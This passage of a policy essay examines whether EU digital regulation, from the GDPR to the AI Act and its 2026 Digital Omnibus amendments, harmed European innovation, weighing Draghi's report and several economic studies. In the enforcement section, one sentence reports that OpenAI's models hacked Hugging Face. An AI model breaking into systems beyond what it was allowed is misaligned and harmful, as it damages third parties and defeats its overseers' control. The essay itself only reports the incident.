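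Draghi reports that developers in the United States have built around 70% of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) since 2017. In the longer volume, he put the American share at 73% and China's at 15%, which leaves 12% for Europe and everyone else. Europe was far behind on these figures, but they count weak and strong models equally and don't explain the gap. The AI Act is an unlikely cause, because the Commission only proposed it in April 2021 and its duties on models did not apply until August 2025. Investment is a more obvious candidate. In 2023, venture capitalists invested an estimated $68 billion in AI in the United States and $8 billion in the EU.

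People often change Draghi's figure on companies leaving Europe when they repeat it. Draghi wrote that European founders started 147 companies between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, and that 40 of these "unicorns" had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) rounds that share, 27%, up to nearly 30% and treats 2008 to 2021 as the years when the companies moved rather than when they started. It also puts the share at about 10% for scale-ups, a much broader group of growing companies.

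Draghi's source was *In search of EU unicorns* (Testa, Compañó and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Commission's research centre that used data ending in mid-2021. Almost all of the 40 moves must therefore have happened before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and all of them more than three years before it became law. The GDPR had applied for about three years by mid-2021, so it could have influenced some of the later moves.

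The share of unicorns that moved will also exaggerate how often start-ups leave, because moving to America may be part of how a company gets the money to become a unicorn. A later analysis by the same research centre, reported by Science|Business, found that only 3% to 4% of start-ups with venture capital relocate, mainly for access to markets and funding. In a study that Science|Business also covered, every company interviewed had moved only in part and kept its technical and research staff in the EU. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence on startup relocation*, add that a "virtual" move to reach foreign investors can even help the home country if the company grows faster as a result. This does not apply when the country loses all of the company's activities. They do recommend that Europe reduce regulatory complexity, along with improving finance, increasing the supply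 of skilled workers and completing the single market.

### Privacy, applications and models

Draghi criticized the GDPR in more detail than any other digital law. The GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. He put the cost of compliance at up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized firm and €10 million for a large one. The €10 million comes from a survey in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million, so it is the most that those companies planned to spend. He also cited an estimate that large companies spend an average of about €1.3 million, plus €1.1 million a year, and a statistical comparison in which European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to similar American firms.

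Draghi had much less to say about the AI Act. In the chapter on computing and AI, he called the ambitions of the Act and the GDPR "commendable", but warned that the two laws were complex and could overlap or contradict each other. He did not discuss high-risk uses separately there, but the criticism fits them best, since a company that uses AI to sort job applications has to follow both laws for the same software.

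Draghi gave the rules on the most capable models one sentence in his chapter on innovation. He noted that the Act places extra requirements on models above a compute threshold, which some state-of-the-art models already exceeded. This was an example within the second of five regulatory barriers, alongside the cost of patents and differences in public procurement. He did not estimate what the requirements would cost. The complaint is strange on its own, because legislators chose the threshold to catch state-of-the-art models. It could become stronger if cheaper computing lets much smaller developers reach the threshold.

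Draghi mostly proposed making the rules more consistent. He wanted the same GDPR enforcement across the EU, simpler rules for small firms, no overlaps with the AI Act, and coordinated "sandboxes" where companies can test new products under supervision. He also suggested reviewing the main AI laws about every three years, because technology could quickly make them obsolete. He recognised a trade-off between strict safeguards and encouraging investment, but wanted lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". These proposals do not support replacing frontier safety rules with voluntary commitments.

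Draghi was blunter when he presented the report. Speaking about the two laws, he said "we are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024).

### From the report to a pause

The Commission built its economic programme for the next five years on Draghi's work. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025), which set out a "Competitiveness Compass" that January, credited him with a "sharp analysis of Europe's predicament". In the Compass, the Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for smaller ones. Draghi's report had described a 25% cut in reporting costs as already announced, so not all of this came from him.

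Two weeks later the Commission said it would withdraw the AI liability directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people sue over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission said it was dropping the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some critics suspected American pressure, because the announcement came on the day of Vance's speech in Paris. The timing is weak evidence, since the Commission's work programme takes months to prepare, but the withdrawal fit the new emphasis on fewer rules.

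The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive was a real loss for people harmed by AI, and it spared both frontier developers and companies using AI from the directive's rules. A revised EU law on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers software, makes evidence easier to obtain, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It leaves out some harms the directive would have covered, such as discrimination.

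European companies had been asking for relief since before the Act was final, and their letters had different targets:

- In June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus and Siemens, objected to the European Parliament's draft rules on foundation models. They warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.
- In September 2024, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and others asked for quick and consistent decisions on using Europeans' data to train AI. This was mostly a complaint about privacy law.
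- In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. They wanted it to cover the rules on general-purpose models as well as those on high-risk uses.

The 2025 letter's complaint about timing was fair. The Commission did not publish the Code of Practice until 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explained began to apply. But the Commission refused to pause anything, and the duties on models took effect on schedule. Mistral, which had wanted the Code postponed, then signed it.

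Draghi returned to the subject on 16 September 2025, at a Brussels conference marking a year since his report. He said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", according to PYMNTS, and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. But he wanted to pause the next stage, which covers high-risk AI in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% relative to American ones (Euronews (2025)).

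By late 2025 Draghi, whose report people cite against European AI regulation, had looked at the rules for frontier models and had not asked for a delay. The rules had applied for only a few weeks when he looked at them, which is too short a time to learn much about their costs. But he attacked the laws he thought harmful, and these rules were not among them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

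The Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus" on 19 November 2025, with one bill amending the AI Act and another covering the GDPR and other data and cybersecurity laws. The AI bill would have started the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states replaced this movable start with fixed dates and added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

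The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June 2026 (CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*). It entered into force on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
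|---|---|---|
| First prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier safety | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
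| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delays are 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year for those inside products. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the law also changes the rules on registering high-risk systems and training staff in AI, and extends some exemptions for small firms to slightly larger ones. Companies may process sensitive personal data in more cases to find and correct bias. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its basic approach and mostly gets new deadlines.

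Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies were supposed to use these standards to translate the law into everyday procedures. This supports the complaint that the EU legislates faster than it can implement, but it doesn't show that the rules are too strict.

The duties on frontier models did not change, but the Commission's AI Office gained a larger role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. The original Act had already given developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

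The new enforcement powers came with ways for outsiders to report problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaints tool for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with developers. According to Mätzler, the first requests for information, in August, were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied.

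A government can also loosen a law by failing to enforce it, and the evidence on enforcement is less reassuring for supporters of the Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, including from an ally of von der Leyen (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National authorities were even less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their main contact for supervision was. This delay matters more for high-risk applications, which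 national authorities mostly police.

Draghi criticized the GDPR most heavily, but the bill to amend it was still going through the EU's legislature in July 2026. The EU therefore loosened the high-risk rules first, which had not yet taken effect.

### Whether Draghi went too far or not far enough

Some critics of EU regulation think the response to Draghi was far too timid. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time. A company that expects to spend €300,000 on compliance in 2026 saves little by spending the same amount in 2027 instead, and it may even be worse off if it has already prepared for the old date. The Euronews analysis of Draghi's 2025 speech faults him for not examining how the Code of Practice affects developers' ability to train on data, a question that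 concerns copyright and privacy more than catastrophic risk.

A better reason to think he understated the harm is that nobody can count the companies that founders never started because of a law, so a report based on existing companies will miss some of the damage. Draghi also pointed out that Parliament and the member states have no method for estimating what their own amendments will cost. The frontier rules came from such amendments. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties on general-purpose models, so its impact assessment did not cover them. The cost of these duties could be modest, as outside estimates suggest, but the EU adopted them without an official estimate.

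Others think politicians quoted Draghi selectively. He wanted investment across the EU to rise by about five percentage points of GDP, partly through joint borrowing. He also wanted more computing power for AI developers, deeper capital markets and better universities. Postponing a law doesn't require the money or difficult agreements between governments that these measures do. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the regulation think tank CERRE, concludes that reforming regulation is not enough because it does not address the underlying causes. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) similarly argues that cutting paperwork does not settle who may use data that a company and its customers create together, which EU laws often leave unclear.

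*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a paper by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, found that the Commission had no rigorous analysis of what its cuts would achieve and was not open enough about who might lose from them. Draghi found almost the same fault in the way the EU passes laws. If legislators should estimate the cost of a rule before adopting it, they should also estimate the benefit of removing it.

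On frontier safety, the charge of selective quotation is the more convincing of the two. Draghi mainly objected to rules that differ between countries and to regulators who disagree. The duties on frontier models are a single set of rules with one enforcer, roughly the design he recommended. He also worried that only large companies could afford to comply, but these duties mostly bind large companies. Opponents of the duties who cite his report have to rely on a sentence about a threshold.

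### Europe as a warning to others

American officials used Europe as a cautionary example well before the Omnibus. In Paris in February 2025, Vance complained about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, and about the legal costs that the GDPR imposes on small firms. He said some firms found it easier to block European users. At his hearing that May, Cruz warned against European-style rules, citing the EU's general approach to technology. Both spoke before the AI Act's duties on models applied, so neither could have been describing the effects of those duties.

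Britain's 2025 action plan made the comparison more politely and without naming the EU. Its claim is about attracting investment, and it could be true of the high-risk rules even if the rules on frontier models had no effect.

The Omnibus makes the warning seem more convincing because it can reasonably be read as an admission that Europe overregulated AI in areas such as hiring and medicine, although missing standards also played a part. That reading does not fit the frontier safety rules. The EU kept its rules on models even though it had an open bill, a friendly majority and a letter from 40 chief executives asking for a delay. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, acknowledged that Washington opposed international AI rules on innovation grounds. According to Uuk, she replied that well-designed regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, and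 that the EU would keep enforcing its own rules.

By Draghi's account, Europe began to fall behind in the mid-1990s, when it failed to make the most of the internet. It is hard to blame AI law for this, because the decline began more than 20 years before the GDPR applied and almost 30 before the AI Act. Older rules may have contributed, since the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995 and many member states had strict labour laws. But Europe had hardly any frontier developers before it regulated them, so a country deciding whether to make such developers test their models can learn little from its experience.

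## What studies of European digital rules show about innovation

Draghi documented Europe's weakness in technology, but he could not show how much regulation had contributed to it. Economists try to measure this by comparing companies that a European law affects heavily with companies it affects less. Most of their studies concern the GDPR, because it has applied since 2018 and reaches almost every business that handles Europeans' data. A few newer studies look for effects of the AI Act.

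### Company profits after the GDPR

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper from Oxford. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that target European consumers, so a simple comparison of European companies with foreign ones would have been misleading. They measured exposure to the law instead:

1. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output that went to the EU in 2010.
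2. They collected the accounts of companies with patents in 61 countries, from 2011 to 2020.
3. They tested whether the more exposed companies did worse from 2018 onwards than less exposed ones in the same country and broad sector.

Profits at exposed companies fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones such as Google and Facebook showed no significant loss.

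The result changed a good deal before it was published in a journal. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) counted only sales to households, because the GDPR protects people, not businesses. They also dropped companies based in the EU and accounted for other shocks to the European economy.

| | Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Frey and Presidente, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
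| Countries | 61 | 31 |
| Companies | 698,124 | 276,638 |
| Profits, all industries | Down 8% | No significant change |
| Sales, all industries | Down 2% | No significant change |
| Technology companies | Small ones lost almost twice the average; large ones were unaffected | Profits down 2.1%, sales unchanged |

"No significant change" in profits across all industries could still include a real loss, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%. The estimate for technology companies is more precise, with a 2.1% fall associated with one standard deviation more exposure to European consumers.

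The accounts of exposed technology companies show higher one-off expenses and wage bills, but no rise in ordinary operating expenses. The effect on profits appeared in 2017, when companies were preparing for the law, and was no longer significant from 2019. This looks like the cost of preparing for a new law, which companies mostly pay once. But the 2019 sample was only about half the usual size, so the evidence that the cost faded is not strong. Frey and Presidente also say they do not necessarily interpret the link as causal.

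Companies with few employees or few assets lost more profit than larger ones, but companies with low sales did not. The database contains too few small companies to establish whether they were hit harder.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) still cited the old figures of 8% and 2% in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, published in April 2026 after the figures had been revised, although their review is generally sceptical of such claims. The revised article is more reliable because it measures exposure to the law more accurately and has been peer reviewed.

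### Venture capital and apps

Investors' behaviour is stronger evidence against the GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare deals in European and American start-ups before and after May 2018. The data covered 97,717 deals between 2014 and 2019, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025).

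American investors led 20.6% fewer European deals each month, relative to American deals, and invested 13.2% less money. European investors made 13% fewer European deals, but that fall was not statistically significant. New companies and those that depended on data suffered most. NBER estimates the loss of American money at about $1.6 billion a year and notes that the pullback eased over time. Some American investors stayed in a smaller role. Deals that combined European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led.

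As in the study of polluting factories, these estimates may exaggerate what Europe lost, because money that moves from Berlin to Boston counts twice.

A revised version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a better design because it adds a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that do not. If American investors had lost interest in Europe as a whole in 2018, they would have pulled out of both kinds of industry. In the data-heavy European industries, rounds that involved Americans and no Europeans fell by 19.2% relative to the rest. This is stronger evidence that the GDPR was the cause, but the effect is narrower, because some of those rounds may have gone ahead with a European partner.

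*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), a peer-reviewed study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, found fewer and smaller deals for European start-ups. Most of the decline came after the law began to apply, and its adoption two years earlier had much less effect.

The most dramatic estimates come from Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), who studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit and halved the entry of new apps. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. Nearly any app might have European users, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison, and the findings depend heavily on the timing of the changes.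 The count of exits also gives an abandoned flashlight app the same weight as a popular messaging service. The fall in entry is more worrying, since nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become popular.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed this literature and concluded that it had largely, though not universally, found harm to companies. He also noted some objective improvements in privacy. These studies make it hard to believe that the GDPR did no harm to European technology.

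### Why privacy rules may not predict the effect of frontier safety rules

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many companies sell or build products on. An app funded by targeted advertising loses revenue when users refuse to share their data. A duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons does not restrict a developer's business in a comparable way, because the developer can still sell the same model to the same customers if it passes.

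The two kinds of law also reach different companies. Frey and Presidente's sample included 23,600 information and communication companies, and the start-ups that lost American investors were mostly young. An expense that deters investors from a company with ten employees may be negligible for OpenAI. The AI Act's duties on models also have a single enforcer, unlike the GDPR.

Evidence from the GDPR could also understate the danger of regulating frontier AI. The GDPR rarely makes a company wait for an official decision before launching a product, whereas a licensing law for frontier models would. A flawed privacy law also does a little damage to many companies, while a badly designed frontier rule could hold back one of the few models that matter to a country's position.

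Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn against generalising from the GDPR to all technology regulation. The GDPR studies are much better evidence about rules for AI applications than about rules for frontier developers, because application rules, like the GDPR, reach thousands of small firms. Frontier rules would probably still bring similar costs in the first year or two, when companies hire lawyers and nobody knows how regulators will interpret the text.

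### AI patents after the Commission proposed the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) studied AI directly in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They identified about 102,000 applications on core AI techniques, such as neural networks and machine learning, among 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They also identified applications on privacy technology and on green technology, which the EU's Green Deal climate programme was meant to encourage. They then compared average yearly applications before and after each set of rules.

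| Technology and rule | Years compared | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, GDPR | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green technology, Green Deal | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| Core AI, AI Act | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

European AI patents grew faster than American ones, though slightly more slowly than those from the rest of the world. In a separate comparison with Britain, European AI patents grew by 87% and British ones by 51%. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the deregulation argument "finds no empirical support".

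Their comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. They date the AI Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, and their data end that year. Companies would have done much of the research behind the 2021 patents before seeing the proposal. Comparing one year with the average of the previous five also produces a large increase whenever a field is growing steadily. If European AI patents had grown by 28% every year since 2016, the 2021 figure would be about 97% above the earlier average, with no change in the trend. Steady growth of 23% a year would give the American figure. The table therefore mostly shows that European AI patenting was growing faster than American AI patenting before anyone proposed a law.

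Tomić and Dragičević made several further checks, which help less than they appear to.

One test counted only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, in order to pick out the more valuable ones. On this measure, European AI patents rose by 126.7% and American ones by 104.9%. Europe had lagged in privacy patents, but on this measure they rose by 70.9% in Europe and 44.2% in the United States. However, European patents pass this filter more easily, because a team spread across Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands counts as three countries, while a team spread across California, Texas and New York counts as one. More cross-border cooperation within Europe could therefore look like a rise in patent quality.

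Another check was synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison from several countries. The best match for the EU's earlier record in AI was a blend of 50% United States, 22% Britain, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland. After the proposal, AI's share of Europe's patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the blend. To test whether this gap was unusual, the exercise was repeated for each of the 11 comparison countries as if it had passed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of 12, which gives a p-value of 0.58, so it could easily be chance. With only 12 places in the ranking, even first place would give a p-value of 0.083, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% standard.

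### What explains the gap in research spending

The paper's most striking number is 1.7%. That is the share of the gap between European and American research spending, as a percentage of GDP, that Tomić and Dragičević attribute to strict regulation. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and related research spending to six factors:

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
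| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The 95% interval for regulation runs from −4% to 9.7%, so it includes zero. The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

The regulation measure is an OECD index of product market rules, which covers state ownership and barriers to starting a business, among other things. It does not cover the GDPR or the AI Act, and the data end before the AI Act became law. The 1.7% figure is a fair objection to blaming Europe's whole research gap on regulation, but it is not evidence of how burdensome AI rules are.

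The method may also understate regulation's share of the blame. Capital markets are fragmented partly because each member state has its own rules on insolvency and securities. Draghi thought inconsistent rules had also reduced demand for venture capital. If he was right, the rows for capital markets and venture capital include some of regulation's effect.

Europe looks worse on a second measure in the same paper, research spending as a share of GDP, which rose by 4.4% in the EU and by 10.5% in the United States between 2018–20 and 2021–23. Tomić and Dragičević argue that this gap has widened gradually since 2005 and did not jump when any of the laws was introduced. That is a reasonable defence, but it applies equally to AI patents. Europe's lead there had also been building for years, so neither trend shows what effect the laws had.

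Subsidies also make it hard to isolate the effect of the rules. The EU paired the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for chips and about €15 billion of research funding for digital technology and industry. Tomić and Dragičević found that regulation and subsidies were so closely correlated (above 0.95) that they could not separate the effects of the two. They acknowledge this but still claim that the rules, combined with industrial policy, "fostered innovation growth". The subsidies could account for all of that growth, and could even have hidden some harm caused by the rules.

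They also found that AI patents followed the growing number of EU policy documents on AI more closely than they followed the date of the proposal. In their view, companies responded to a clear signal of where policy was going. But the growth of AI could easily have prompted the documents instead, since officials write more about a technology when it is taking off.

### Whether inventors are leaving

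Tomić and Dragičević tested a claim often made by Draghi's supporters, that Europeans invent things and American companies profit from them. They compared where the inventors of AI patents lived with where the companies that applied for them were based. In every year from 2018 to 2022, European companies applied for more patents on the work of inventors living in the United States than American companies did on the work of inventors living in the EU, although the gap fell from 47 patents to 22. In 2022, the totals were about 98 and 77 patents' worth of work, respectively.

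The patent data show that American companies relied little on inventors in Europe, who contributed only 3% to 4% of their AI patents. The data cannot show whether there is a brain drain, because they record where inventors live, not where they came from. A French researcher who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor at an American company. The numbers are also small, and some of the flow towards Europe probably comes from European multinationals with laboratories in the United States.

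### New companies, medical devices and adoption

A thesis completed in Milan in December 2025 suggests the opposite of the patent study. It used Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, to follow more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After April 2021, the number of new AI companies in the EU fell significantly relative to the number in the United States. The result held in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight, temporary effect in the same data.

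The two findings are compatible. Large, established companies file many of Europe's patents, and they can absorb the cost of a new law. A draft law that classed recruitment software as high-risk might well deter someone from founding a company to sell it. So the AI Act could have discouraged founders without affecting research at a company like Siemens.

But the thesis also measures a relative fall, which can happen because America speeds up. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the proposal. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI later had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. Suppose Europe and America each produced 1,000 AI companies a year, and ChatGPT raised the number to 1,100 in Europe and 1,200 in America. A difference-in-differences study would show European growth falling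 ten percentage points behind America's after the proposal, even though the law had deterred no founders. A difference of this kind is likely because America had more AI engineers and venture capital available when ChatGPT arrived. Start-up databases also tend to add young companies late, which makes the most recent years the least reliable.

In a healthcare study, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (*AI & Society*), Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared approvals of AI medical devices, new patents and venture funding before and after the Act was announced. Over six years, they found no sustained, statistically significant change. The exception was OECD data, in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. Such a difference may have many causes and is weaker evidence than a break in the trend.

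This is evidence against the prediction that medical AI would suffer as soon as the EU announced the Act. It cannot show what happens once companies have to comply, because the Omnibus has postponed the duties on AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028.

Ion's master's thesis, *AI in Business* (2025), compared France with Britain and found that business adoption of AI was 35 percentage points lower with an AI policy in place. The comparison covers only two countries and one year under the policy, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in France or Britain at the time. Hardly any of the AI Act's duties applied yet, so the Act could not believably have caused a drop that large. Ion advises caution and says the question needs more years of data.

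### What start-ups expected

Critics of the AI Act also cite surveys conducted before it became law. The best known is Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which they ran with AI associations in several European countries. 113 start-ups answered in October and November 2022, followed by about 15 venture capital firms.

About half the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and around 16% expected it to help them. About 12% were considering moving abroad or giving up AI, though the survey's summary gives this figure as 16%, apparently by mistake. Between 33% and 50% thought their main product could be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. Among the investors, 73% (about 11 people) expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive.

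Liebl and Klein acknowledge that their sample was a small part of the industry and that they could not tell how well respondents knew the law. A third of the start-ups had not studied it before the survey. The questionnaire also quoted the Commission's cost estimate immediately before the question about cost, and people who have no idea what something will cost tend to stay close to a number they have just read. Half the answers fell between €160,000 and €330,000, but this is weak evidence for the Commission's estimate.

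The most useful answer came from an investor whose firm had already turned its first significant investment in a high-risk European AI start-up into an American company because of the risk of such rules. One case cannot show how common this was, but it is better evidence than even many predictions. The 2025 survey, despite its own faults, is more informative than this one because it asked developers about delays they had experienced.

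None of these answers concerned frontier safety rules. Although 45% of the start-ups described their product as "general-purpose AI", the questionnaire's definition included tools for translation and image recognition. Hardly any of the start-ups would have trained a model near the final Act's threshold for systemic risk.

### Why nobody has a clean test

Most of these studies rely on April 2021, the date of the Commission's proposal, which is the wrong date for frontier AI. The proposal contained no duties on general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, and they did not apply until August 2025. The patent study and the Milan thesis both stop before the frontier rules became law, so any effect they measured was a reaction to a draft about applications.

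Too much else happened in between. Central banks in Europe and America raised interest rates sharply from 2022, which hurt start-ups everywhere, but especially where capital was already scarce. ChatGPT, released that November, then redirected investment towards AI. Researchers cannot easily remove its effect by treating the release as a second event. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, tried this in four ways with European data on hiring and employment. In three of them, the groups compared were already diverging before the release.

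A comparison between Europe and America also has the wrong control group, because the AI Act covers American developers that sell in the EU. If the Act slowed OpenAI, Google and Mistral alike by a month, the gap between European and American developers would not change, and the comparison would show no effect. Researchers on the GDPR avoided this problem by measuring how much each company sold to Europeans. That method works badly for frontier developers, because almost all the leading American ones sell in Europe.

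Then there is the shortage of developers. Bertamini and colleagues show how little a study can detect when a few units supply most of the information. The smallest effect that it has an 80% chance of finding is roughly

(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × the standard error,

where the two t values come from a statistical table and grow rapidly as the effective number of independent groups falls. Suppose that the standard error is 5 percentage points:

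| Effective number of groups | Smallest effect the study can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Very many | 14 points |
| 3 | 27 points |
| 2 | 70 points |

More data on the same groups helps only if it reduces the standard error. In one example, a panel of 24 countries behaved as if it contained only two or three, because Türkiye or Estonia dominated the result. A comparison of the EU with the United States has only two groups. When such a study finds "no significant effect" of a safety rule, it may have been able to detect only a very large effect.

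Because of this weakness, neither supporters nor critics of the AI Act can use an insignificant result or a fall relative to America to prove whether it did damage.

### A study that could isolate frontier safety rules

A better study would compare models from the same company on either side of the AI Act's compute threshold, because the heavier duties on severe risks apply only to models above it. Both groups face the same interest rates, privacy law and enthusiasm for AI, and both need documentation and a copyright policy, so a difference between them would mainly reflect those heavier duties.

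Researchers could, for example, measure how long Europeans wait for a model after its American release. Suppose a company's frontier models reached Europe 10 days late and its smaller ones 5 days late before August 2025, and 16 and 6 days late afterwards. The delay grew by 6 days for frontier models and 1 day for smaller ones, so the estimated effect of the safety duties is 5 days. Researchers could repeat the comparison around August 2026 to see whether enforcement made a difference.

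That would miss any delay that affects every country at once, which is likely if a company runs its safety tests before releasing a model anywhere. To measure such a delay, researchers would need the company's own records: when training ended, when each test began and ended, how many hours staff spent on compliance, and which tests the company already ran before the law. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep these records private. But they could share them in confidence with independent researchers, and a company that says the rules are crippling it has an obvious reason to do so.

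Researchers should also count models that developers deliberately keep just below the threshold. A cluster there would suggest that companies find the duties expensive, and leaving those models out would understate the cost of the rules. American state laws allow a similar comparison because their strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue.

Even this study would have limited statistical power. If delays typically vary by 20 days from one model to the next, 15 frontier models before the law and 15 after it would be enough to detect an average delay of about three weeks. The smaller models in the comparison would add some uncertainty. The study could therefore detect a rule that delays developers by a month, but would probably miss one that delays them by five days, which is about what Alexander's estimate implies.

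A study of frontier AI rules would also need to record their benefits. If an evaluation finds that a model can help someone attack a power grid and the company spends two weeks fixing the problem, a study that measured only release dates would count those two weeks as harm.

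## How binding rules could help competitiveness

If European laws did little to cause Europe's weakness in technology, that would show only that such laws can be fairly harmless. Some supporters of binding rules go further and argue that a good rule makes a country's developers stronger. It could do this by prompting useful innovation, making investment less risky, protecting models from theft, or winning public trust and preventing a backlash after an accident.

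### Bradford's "false choice"

Bradford (2024), the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, defends the more modest claim. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she argues that the technological gap between the US and the EU comes from more basic features of the American legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to copy, rather than from lax American laws and strict European ones. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, describe several such features: investors who tolerate risk, founders who can commit a company to a big bet, and labour laws that make it cheaper to hire people for a project that may fail.

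The main weakness of Bradford's argument is that even if the gap has several large causes, regulation can be another. American investors pulled back from European start-ups after the GDPR. A government can also amend a law much faster than it can build a capital market, so regulation may be worth fixing first even if it is a minor cause. Meyers and de Streel, who were not replying to Bradford, see growing evidence that much regulation creates more costs than opportunities, and think this is more likely for digital rules than for environmental ones. Their project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, and they reject deregulation as a general cure.

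Bradford has a good answer to people who blame Europe's whole lag on its laws. But governments cannot use her thesis to judge whether a particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the laws she discusses are mainly about privacy, competition and online content.

### Innovation that pays for itself

The idea that strict rules can make companies more competitive comes from environmental economics. Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, proposed it in 1991, and it became known as the Porter hypothesis. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, explain how it could work:

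1. Companies miss profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and incomplete information.
2. A strict rule forces them to examine a part of the business that they had neglected.
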